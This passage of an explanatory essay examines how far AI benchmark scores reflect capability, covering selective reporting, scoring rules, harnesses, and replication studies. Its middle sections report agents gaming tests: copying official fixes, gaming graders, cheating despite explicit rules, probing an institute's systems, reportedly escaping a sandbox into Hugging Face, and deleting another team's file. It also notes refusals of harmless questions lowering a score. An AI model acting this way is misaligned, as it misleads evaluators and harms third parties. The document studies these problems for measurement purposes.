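OSWorld tests whether a model can operate a computer. Astra's 72.6% is higher than Opus 5's score in OpenAI's table but lower than Opus 5's score in Anthropic's. The two companies used different sets of tasks, and Anthropic had corrected some of the grading. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* reports 49.6% for the new model, slightly below Opus 5. Comparing that 49.6% with Anthropic's figures instead would make Meta seem far ahead.

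A company can also change its choices after publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post. Astra's rate of false statements on an internal test fell from 4.2% to 2% and later returned to 4.2%. Fable 5.1's score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. All the scores for that tier are consistent with a set of 41 problems, so the first drop would be only four problems. Two other changes favoured Anthropic. OpenAI said it was correcting the figures to give its best estimate of the available models' performance. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late revisions are common because the model version and test settings are often still changing just before a launch. He wants companies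 to say what they changed, which would let readers tell a correction from a search for a better number.

### How a scoring rule changes the order

Benchmark designers also have to decide how to combine the results of many tasks. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, studied benchmarks in which a model rewrites part of a program to make it run faster. One of them, GSO, counts a task as solved if the program becomes at least as fast as it did with a human expert's changes. Another, SWE-fficiency, divides the model's speedup by the expert's to get a ratio $r_i$ for each task, then takes the harmonic mean:

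$$H = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/\max(r_i,\,0.001)} .$$

A model that matches the expert on all 498 tasks scores 1. If a model matches the expert on 497 tasks but gets the minimum ratio of 0.001 on the remaining one, it scores $498/(497+1000)$, or 0.33. GSO's rule would give the same model 99.8%.

Eight models had results on both GSO and SWE-fficiency, and the official rankings ordered 9 of the 28 pairs of models differently. GPT-5 was seventh on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency. Rescoring the SWE-fficiency results with GSO's rule reduced the number of differently ordered pairs to six, so the scoring rule explains some of the difference and the tasks explain the rest. On SWE-fficiency, each model's ten worst tasks accounted for between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in its score. Raising the minimum ratio to 0.5 limited how much any one task could lower a score. It also changed the ranks of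 six of the eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, which fell from first to third.

A heavy penalty makes sense for a user who can't tolerate even one severe slowdown, and the rule itself isn't gaming because it applies to every model. But a company launching GPT-5 would have had an obvious reason to quote SWE-fficiency and leave out GSO.

### Choosing which benchmarks to show

Suppose two companies have equally good models, which are tested on twenty unrelated benchmarks, and each model has an even chance of winning any one of them. Each model has a better than 99% chance of winning at least five, so both companies could probably publish a table of five wins without changing any scores.

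It is hard to prove that a company left out a benchmark because of the result. Anthropic's table for Fable 5.1 includes SWE-Bench Pro, where Fable 5.1 beat Sol by 81.2% to 64.6%. OpenAI left that benchmark out of Astra's launch table, but it had already stopped recommending the test because of broken tasks. OpenAI also published results for several benchmarks on which Astra lost, including Humanity's Last Exam, where Astra scored 57.2% and Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

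Companies have even more freedom with internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI gave no results for other companies' models and didn't say how it had chosen or checked the tasks. Anthropic likewise compared Claude Opus 4.7 only with its own previous model on an internal coding test. Outsiders can't check whether such a test favours the new model, or how many other tests the company tried.

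One advantage of secret tests is that their questions are less likely to leak. OpenAI made its test of recent browser vulnerabilities because it worried that models had seen the older ones. Astra scored 39.0% on it, compared with 100% on the public ExploitBench, although some of the newer vulnerabilities may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules. Companies also don't always win their own tests. Meta published an internal index of how well models follow instructions, on which Muse Spark 1.3 came third, behind Sol and Opus 5.

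### FrontierMath

A benchmark from an outside organisation can raise similar problems if a developer pays for it. Epoch AI had mathematicians write new, unpublished problems for FrontierMath, and in late 2024 it reported that leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. That December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25%.

OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had apparently told Epoch AI to keep this secret until the day OpenAI unveiled o3. A contractor for Epoch AI then complained on the forum LessWrong that mathematicians had contributed problems without knowing who was paying. According to Branford and Kraft, OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally.

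Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, replied on LessWrong that the group should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, except for a set that Epoch AI was holding back for its own tests. He also noted that OpenAI staff had publicly called FrontierMath strongly held out, meaning that they kept it out of training. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was genuine but said the group could not vouch for it until it had run its own tests on the model.

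In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released version of OpenAI's o3, which scored about 10%. This doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on the answers, because the released model was not the one from December, and OpenAI may have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different selection of problems. But a developer that can see a test's questions and answers can keep a promise not to train on them and still use them to choose between versions of a model or decide which settings to announce.

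### The best setup as part of the product

Customers often buy a model together with its developer's harness, which is a good argument for testing the two together. In an announcement that Willison quotes, Meta says it trained Muse Spark 1.2 alongside its coding program, Muse Code, so that they would work best as a pair. Testing that model with unfamiliar tools could understate how well it works for Muse Code customers. ARC Prize's standard harness had a similar effect on Astra because it did not preserve the hidden reasoning that OpenAI's service can keep. TNW notes that any developer can turn that feature on.

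A uniform harness therefore suits some models better than others. ARC Prize still wants one because it shows how models compare when they all get the same help. The organization now publishes both results with labels. Someone who plans to build their own software around a model may care more about the standard score, while someone buying a finished coding assistant should look at the score with the assistant's own harness.

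Giving each model its best harness creates another problem, because somebody has to find that harness. Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 until Nvidia built a harness with which it cleared every level. OpenAI's launch table listed the 30.2% score. A company launching its own model has little reason to spend weeks finding the best harness for a rival's model.

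## Scores earned without doing the task

An AI agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Benchmark designers have to provide these tools because most of the work is impossible without them. But the tools can also let an agent pass the test without doing the task. An agent with web access can look up a published answer, and one that can edit files may be able to change something the grader depends on.

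### Two kinds of shortcut

Suppose the designers of RepairTest, the invented benchmark, left each project's later history, including the official fix, in the same folder as the faulty code. An agent could copy the fix and pass, even if the fault was too recent for the model to have memorised the fix in training. Another agent might leave the fault in place and add code that handles only the tested cases.

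Hamin and Edelman, writing for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), call the first kind of shortcut "solution contamination" and the second "grader gaming". They count both as cheating, regardless of the model's motives, because both make the score a worse measurement. A loose grader can even reward an agent for doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) identified this flaw in the benchmark τ-bench.

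### How training rewards shortcuts

In reinforcement learning, a grader that only runs tests gives a copied fix the same reward as an original one. Suppose an agent passes 50% of its training tasks when it works out the repair itself and 95% when it looks up the fix. In a simplified version of training, the agent's next round of attempts uses the two methods in the proportions found among its successes so far. If $o_t$ is the ratio of look-ups to honest attempts in round $t$, then

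$$o_{t+1} = o_t \times \frac{0.95}{0.50} .$$

If look-ups start at 2% of attempts, they reach about 93% after ten rounds. They would spread faster on harder tasks, because honest attempts succeed less often. Leaving the shortcut open and rewarding every pass is enough to cause this, even if nobody at the developer intends it.

*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a similar case at Poolside, an AI company. Over one weekend, a model in training gained 20% on SWE-Bench Pro and reached about 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard. The company could have published that score in good faith, but the staff suspected a shortcut because the model's results on other benchmarks hadn't jumped. They found that the test files included the projects' later history.

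### What an agent can score without solving anything

In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley reported that they had built an automated agent to exploit eight prominent agent benchmarks. According to R&D World, it scored 100% on five of them and roughly 100% on a sixth without solving any tasks. It scored about 98% on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, the test of operating a computer.

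A follow-up paper, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), presents BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to audit a benchmark in three stages. The agent first maps how the benchmark runs and grades its tasks, then checks it for eight common classes of flaw, and finally builds an exploit and runs it to see what it scores. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model taking the test.

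BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, and reported 219 separate flaws. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, and those affecting every task produced the near-perfect scores. Two problems were especially common: the agent and the grader shared an environment, or the grader trusted results that the agent could alter.

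These results show what BenchJack could do when it was told to get the highest score without performing the tasks and could study the benchmark's code beforehand. A model taking the test is normally told to do the task and may never try a shortcut. The tester may also have blocked some shortcuts. Epoch AI, for example, blocks network access and deletes all project history from after each bug report, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes similar precautions but warns that they may be incomplete and that the official copies of the benchmark may still lack them.

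Showing that a published score was inflated requires examining the runs behind it. For example, the developer of the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench, but Wang and colleagues report that the model copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from official fixes in the projects' histories. Excluding those answers lowers the score to about 61%, though the model might have solved some of those tasks without copying.

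### How often agents cheat

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode, found one of the higher rates. It tested 22 models from seven developers on 23 medium-difficulty tasks from Cybench, a collection of hacking puzzles. In each puzzle, the agent must find a hidden string, called a flag, by exploiting a weakness in a program or breaking a code. The puzzles come from past competitions, and people have published solutions to many of them. The agents had access to web search.

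Each model attempted each task once under each of three sets of instructions, for 1,518 runs in total. An AI model read every transcript for signs of cheating, a program searched for suspicious actions, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. With no instruction about cheating, the models passed 210 of 506 attempts, or 41.5%. The auditors found cheating in 78 of those passes (37.1%), and counting them as failures lowered the pass rate to 26.1%. Only one of the 22 models never cheated, and it passed no tasks.

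CAISI had found far less cheating on the same benchmark in 2025. It used an AI tool to search its old test logs, had people confirm each success the tool flagged, and found that agents had solved the task by cheating in 0.3% of Cybench runs. The table lists these figures alongside others.

| Study | Test | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamin and Edelman | Cybench | Successful cheating, as a share of all runs | 0.3% |
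| Hamin and Edelman | CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, on known software flaws | Successful cheating, as a share of all runs | 4.8% |
| Meerkat, cited by Kouremetis and colleagues | Cybench | Passes that involved cheating, as a share of passes | 3.4% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | 23 Cybench tasks | Passes that involved cheating, as a share of passes | 37.1% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | 23 Cybench tasks | Attempted cheating, as a share of all runs | 33.0% |

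Part of the gap between CAISI's 0.3% and Dreadnode's 37.1% arises because CAISI divided by all runs and Dreadnode divided by successful ones. Dreadnode's 78 cheated passes are 15.4% of its 506 runs, which is still about fifty times CAISI's rate.

The models and tools explain some of the rest. CAISI's logs included many older models, such as GPT-4o, and CAISI found that only two, o3 and GPT-5, had solved Cybench tasks with answers from the internet. Its agents had to reach the web through general programming tools, whereas Dreadnode's had a search tool. CAISI also required evidence that cheating had produced the solution, while Dreadnode flagged any search that named the puzzle or its competition, even if the agent never opened a published solution. CAISI's rates are lower bounds, and it reported that failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones.

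Whether searching for a solution is cheating when no rule forbids it is debatable. Dreadnode's baseline instructions allowed the agents to use all their tools, so searching wasn't disobedient, but it still spoiled the test as a measure of hacking skill. Some agents kept cheating even when Dreadnode added a rule against it. The share of runs with attempted cheating fell from 33.0% to 18.6% with the rule, and to 8.5% with a sterner warning.

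Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same behaviour in tests that had rules from the start. AISI used an AI monitor to read transcripts of its cybersecurity tests, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all five models attempted to cheat at least some of the time. CyberScoop lists three of the models as OpenAI's and two as Anthropic's. GPT-5.4's rate of attempted cheating was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no attempt has inflated its published results, because its staff review the transcripts by hand.

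A failed attempt to cheat can do harm even though it doesn't raise the score. In one AISI test that a setup error had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's systems, and set off a security alert. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

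### How much cheating adds to a score

An agent that looks up an answer might have been able to work it out. Let $S$ be the published score, $c$ the share of passes that involved a shortcut, and $q$ the share of those that the agent would have earned anyway. The inflation is

$$b = S\,c\,(1-q) .$$

Dreadnode treats $q$ as zero when it reports a drop from 41.5% to 26.1%, which is too harsh. In its own data, 21 of the 22 models passed 205 tasks without the first anti-cheating rule and 204 with it, while their cheated passes fell from 75 to 30. The remaining model's run failed under the rule. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks without the rule, only eight of them without cheating, and 20 with it, all without cheating. Under the sternest warning, the 22 models solved 34.4% of tasks without cheating. That is probably a better estimate of their ability than 26.1%, and it puts the inflation at about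 seven points instead of fifteen. Results for single models are less reliable, since chance could move a model's total by about four tasks.

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, measured the inflation more directly. An AI auditor first read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved the known fix, mostly from the web and sometimes from the project's history. Cursor then reran the test with the history removed and nearly all internet access blocked, and the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

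The formula gives a $q$ of about 0.74, so Opus 4.8 could apparently have solved roughly three quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix. This is only an estimate, because blocking the internet may also have stopped some legitimate research, which would make the inflation look too large. The model could also still use fixes it had memorised in training.

The effect was uneven enough to change the order of models. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, scored 79.2% in the ordinary setup, ahead of GPT-5.4's 79.0%. With the shortcuts closed, GPT-5.4 led by 75.2% to 71.6%. Composer also had the largest drop in the study on SWE-Bench Pro, from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor had no commercial reason to exaggerate that result. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a similar finding by Chinese researchers, whose corrected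 version of the benchmark lowered the score of one of the highest-ranked models by 21.48 points.

### SWE-Bench Pro loses its place in an index

The copying on SWE-Bench Pro became widely known in May 2026, when the data company Datacurve published an audit alongside its own coding benchmark, DeepSWE. VentureBeat reported that agents had passed tasks by reading official fixes left in the project history. According to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026), Datacurve found this in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but most models didn't do it. Kouremetis and colleagues cite a Datacurve figure of 18 to 25% for the Claude Opus models, which is higher because it counts only runs that passed.

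Datacurve was criticising a competitor, but Cursor's results support its main point. The results also suggest that copying didn't always raise scores much. Closing the shortcuts lowered Opus 4.6's score by less than one point, perhaps because the model could have solved most of the tasks whose solutions it had looked up, or because it copied less in Cursor's setup.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines benchmarks into indices for comparing models, then replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in two of its indices, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, a DeepLearning.AI article. The copied fixes and the broken tasks that OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro were both good reasons for the change. The firm has since dropped DeepSWE from its main index too. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine evaluations for version 5.0.1, and neither benchmark is among them.

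### Do newer models cheat less?

Cursor's results suggested that newer Claude models cheat more. At maximum effort on SWE-bench Multilingual, closing the shortcuts lowered the scores of Opus 4.6 by 0.3 points, Opus 4.7 by 4.3 points and Opus 4.8 by 9.1 points. OpenAI's models showed no similar trend. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal.

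*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured reward hacking rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero on one set of tasks with no internet access. Kouremetis and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research and OpenAI that found reinforcement learning makes models more sensitive to what a grader prefers than to what users or developers want.

In December 2026, news reports said that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated far less than rivals. The reports described results from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of safety tests from the AI security company Gray Swan. Its cheating test covers 20 models, and its tasks are private. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable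 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

This is mainly a comparison between developers at one date, so it doesn't show that cheating has fallen over time. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon, at 8.0%, did much better than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the two may differ in more than age. The tasks resemble ordinary office and engineering work more than a public benchmark. In one, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. A model that behaves well on these tasks might still look up a published fix on SWE-Bench Pro, particularly if nobody has told it not to.

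Developers have a reason beyond honest scores to train models not to cheat. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. But a low cheating rate on a test is hard to interpret if the model can tell it is being tested, a problem Jain raises for agent benchmarks in general. A more direct check would be to repeat Cursor's experiment on the December models, running the same public benchmark with the shortcuts available and then blocked.

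## How far scores still track capability

Cursor could measure cheating by closing a shortcut and running the same benchmark again. That doesn't work if a model has memorised the answers or been trained heavily for one kind of question. Testers then have to rewrite the test with new questions and measure how much scores drop. Researchers were doing this before language models became products.

### Fresh copies of old tests

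By 2019, researchers had been testing image classifiers on the same ImageNet photographs for years, and many suspected that they had tuned their models to those photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test by repeating the original procedure. They collected new images from Flickr, paid workers to judge which ones showed the intended object, and chose 10,000. They also made a new test for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new ImageNet test and by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 test, but the models kept nearly the same order on both tests.

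The newest models lost the least accuracy on the new images. Each extra point of accuracy on the old ImageNet test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and for CIFAR-10 the figure was about 1.7. If tuning had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers had had the longest to learn from results on the old images. The improvement across models was therefore real, even though each model's score was lower on the new tests.

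Most of the ImageNet drop probably occurred because the new images were harder. Recht and colleagues had matched new images to old ones by the share of workers who recognised the object. With only a few workers per image, that share depended partly on chance, so some of the new images they selected were harder than they seemed. Logan Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), and the unexplained drop shrank from 11.7 points to about 3.6.

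Competitions on the website Kaggle largely avoid such differences in difficulty, because the organisers usually split one set of test data in two. Competitors can submit repeatedly and see their scores on one part throughout the contest, while the other part decides the final ranking. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared the two scores in more than a hundred competitions. They found little evidence of substantial inflation, even though competitors had prizes to win and had tried many versions. The two scores mostly put entries in the same order, except those that were nearly tied. But competitors could not normally look up the test answers, so the study covers repeated attempts and not leaks.

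The best-known fresh copy of a language-model benchmark is GSM1k, which Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI describe in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). It contains about 1,200 new problems that people wrote in the style of GSM8K without help from AI. The researchers matched the two sets on the number of steps, the size of the answers and how often people solved the problems.

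Some models scored up to eight points lower on the new problems, while many of the leading ones lost little or nothing. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text also tended to lose more, which suggests that memorization explained part of the gap. All the models could still solve many problems they had never seen. A high-scoring model was therefore probably capable, but one whose score was inflated by eight points could rank above a slightly better model whose score was not inflated.

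### Why an order can outlast the scores

Quanta Magazine quotes Moritz Hardt as calling benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Hardt's explanation for their success is that they only had to put models in the right order. An accuracy of 80% depends on which photographs the designers happened to pick, and a harder batch would lower it. But a harder batch lowers every model's accuracy. If the scores on the new test follow a rising line,

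$$S_{\text{new}} = m\,S_{\text{old}} + c \quad (m > 0),$$

the order stays the same whatever the values of $m$ and $c$. With $m = 1.1$ and $c = -20$, for example, models that scored 80% and 75% on the old test score 68% and 62.5% on the new one. Both scores were poor predictions, but anyone who used them to choose the better model chose correctly.

Hardt and Olawale Salaudeen ran a harder test of this in *ImageNot* (2024). They built a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately unlike it in other ways, and trained well-known model designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Researchers who had picked a design for its ImageNet score had apparently found one that learned well from images in general.

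In those experiments, every model was trained on the same images, so the ranking compared their designs. Language models differ in their training data and in how much they have been trained on the kind of question in the test, so their scores need not follow one line. This is why rankings became more consistent across benchmarks when Hardt and colleagues gave every model the same training on such questions before testing.

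In extreme cases, leaderboard rankings can badly misrepresent capability. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), researchers deliberately trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the test material of HELM Lite, a collection of ten benchmarks. It achieved strong leaderboard scores without learning to do the tasks in general. In one set of experiments, the researchers trained it on nine of the benchmarks and tested it on the tenth, to separate memorisation from ability.

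An ordinary model's scores on some benchmarks are a good guide to its scores on others. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) presents BenchPress, which predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from its known ones. When two models were at least five points apart on a benchmark, the predictions ranked them correctly 92.1% of the time. The predictions would be less accurate if developers were greatly raising their models' scores on a few benchmarks and leaving the rest alone. But a developer that prepared its model equally hard for every popular benchmark would also get predictable scores. The 92.1% figure also excludes models less than five points apart, and the leading models are often that close.

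### Replications since 2025

Two sets of tasks can rank models differently even if nobody has gamed either. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) introduces a new benchmark and compares its public tasks with a held-out set. For 25 ranked entries, the two sets' rankings had a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.87, so they put about 93% of pairs in the same order and differed on roughly 20 of the 300. Scores differed by 2.7 points on average. Developers had not yet had time to target the benchmark, so these differences are roughly what chance and the choice of tasks produce without gaming.

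The differences are much larger for GDPval, a popular benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations. Mercor, which supplies AI developers with data written by experts, added its own tasks to the benchmark and published scores on both versions.

| Model | Original GDPval | Mercor's extended version | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
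| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Six of the ten pairs of models change order, but four of those changes come from Fable 5, which moves from last to first. The other two are between models that were less than a point apart on the original. The four models besides Fable 5 were within 1.5 points of each other on the public tasks, so almost any change to the test could have reordered them.

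Uneven preparation for the public tasks would produce this pattern, but so would several innocent causes. Fable 5 may suit the kinds of task that Mercor added, or something specific to the original test may have lowered its score. The new tasks may also be harder, since GSM1k was matched to its original for difficulty but Mercor doesn't report doing the same. Mercor also benefits commercially if developers believe that public tests are no longer reliable.

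Later figures in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* show a more even drop on another extended benchmark. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Muse Spark Open were practically tied on the original, with scores between 94.6% and 96.0%. On the extended version they scored 9 to 11 points lower but were still practically tied, within 0.2 points of each other.

Another way to correct a ranking is to discount the questions that a model has demonstrably seen. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some base models could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in the prompt. When the researchers gave no credit for those questions, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed. This correction is harsh, because a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorised, but a model that can reproduce the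 answers has had an advantage that others on the leaderboard may not have had.

### The Rosetta Stone test for gaming

Fresh copies cover one benchmark at a time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked for gaming across many benchmarks at once. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale by fitting 1,324 scores to the equation

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big).$$

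$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The S-shaped function $\sigma$ converts the result into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

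To test for gaming, the researchers divided benchmarks into two groups. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight large AI developers had ever published its own model's score on it. The benchmarks that none of them had publicised tended to be newer and harder, so the researchers limited both groups to benchmarks from 2024 onwards, which left nine publicised and ten unpublicised. They then estimated each model's capability from each group separately. If developers were gaming the benchmarks they publicised, models should look more capable on those. The researchers included one benchmark in both groups to put the estimates on the same scale, and they repeated the calculation with different shared benchmarks.

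Models looked 0.12 units more capable on the publicised benchmarks. Ho and colleagues describe this as a sixth of a year's progress, though at their average rate of 0.55 units a year it is closer to a fifth. When they divided the benchmarks at random, they found a difference as large between 10% and 37% of the time, depending on the shared benchmark, so the result is not statistically significant.

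With only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily have missed a modest effect. Even 0.12 units would matter near the top, where the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of each other. If some of those models had gained 0.12 units from gaming and others nothing, several could be ranked in the wrong order.

A more basic limitation is that the equation can absorb inflation. Suppose every model's performance on a publicised benchmark is inflated by the same amount $g$ on the capability scale. Then

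$$\sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m + g - D_b)\big) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - (D_b - g))\big).$$

The right-hand side describes models with no score inflation taking a benchmark that is easier by $g$. Both cases produce the same scores, so the fitted equation can treat the benchmark as easier and leave the capability estimates unchanged. It can also account for inflation that grows in proportion to capability by giving the benchmark a steeper slope. This check is therefore better suited to finding inflation that only some models have, and is a poor way to tell whether gaming has exaggerated the rate of progress.

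The labels are also a crude guide to which benchmarks developers trained for, since a developer can train for a benchmark without publishing a score on it, or publish a score once without having trained for it. Training for a benchmark in one group could also raise scores in the other and shrink the difference between them. For example, SWE-bench Verified counted as publicised and GSO as unpublicised, but both require a model to change real software.

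Finally, the researchers left out systems built for one benchmark, such as the many harnesses tailored to SWE-bench Verified. This makes sense for estimating general capability, but it removes some of the most likely cases of gaming. Epoch AI had also run some of the benchmarks itself with consistent settings, so those scores exclude any gain from developers choosing their own settings.

The Rosetta Stone result is reasonable evidence against large, uneven inflation on the benchmarks that developers advertise. It also supports combining benchmarks. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with METR's "time horizons", which measure the length of task a model can be expected to complete, based on how long the task takes a human. The combined estimate explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. SWE-bench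 Verified predicted time horizons less accurately than using the average for every model.

### Scores against real work

A time horizon is still a test result. Epoch AI went further by giving models tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the organisation graded the results by the standards it applies to employees, with 100% meaning that it could hand the task over to the model. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, and their work on every task would have needed revision if an employee had submitted it.

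The companies' next models no longer scored equally. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% in November, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Yet the two were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the Rosetta Stone method. None of the six models tested met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

The evidence is too thin to conclude that OpenAI had trained its model for benchmarks and Anthropic had trained its model for work. The October round had only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, an average over 11 tasks has a standard error of about 7.5 points. A 17-point gap would then probably reflect a real difference on work like Epoch AI's, but the size of that difference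 would be very uncertain.

An overall tie can also hide large differences between subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the index by subject for the previous pair of models. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering. An employer with no use for mathematics could reasonably prefer Fable 5.1 despite its lower overall score. By late October, the index's estimate for Fable 5.1 had risen to 166, a change as large as the overall gap Lee reported.

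Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis tested models on 206 tasks in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. The tasks came from fields where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design, law, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, though they judged it bad at software engineering. They left out industries such as government and real estate because they thought expensive models would have less effect there. That choice is defensible, but choosing different industries could change the ranking.

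### Right once and right every time

A model that usually gets a task right may still be hard to use if nobody can predict when it will fail. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested this with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times without tools.

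The usual score is the share of answers that are correct. The researchers' stricter score estimates the chance that a model would get 16 attempts in a row right, four on each question in a family. If a model is right $c_j$ times out of six on question $j$, its strict score for the family is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \binom{c_j}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4} .$$

Suppose a model always answers three of the questions correctly and gets the fourth right five times out of six. Its ordinary score for the family is 96%, but its strict score is 33%.

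GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on the ordinary measure, single-try accuracy, and 92.4% on the strict measure of reliability. Fable 5.2 scored 93.4% and 73.7%, so the gap between the two models grew from about four points to nearly 19. But the models ranked almost the same on both measures. Of the 153 pairs of models in the main results, only two pairs switched order, and one other pair tied on single-try accuracy. For this set of questions, single-try accuracy was an excellent guide to which of two models was more reliable, but it poorly indicated the size of the difference.

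These failures can occur without gaming. About half of the shortfall in the strict score came from questions that a model always got wrong, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right. Errors in reading images accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Refusals to answer harmless questions also lowered Fable 5.2's strict score by 2.5 points.

GPT-6.2 Astra leads here but trailed on Epoch AI's work tasks. The table compares the two models on each test.

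| Test | GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Roughly level |
| Epoch AI's own work tasks | Fable 5.2 ahead by 17 points |
| *Humanity's First Exam*, single try | Astra ahead by 4.4 points |
| *Humanity's First Exam*, strict score | Astra ahead by 18.7 points |
| GDPx | Astra first |

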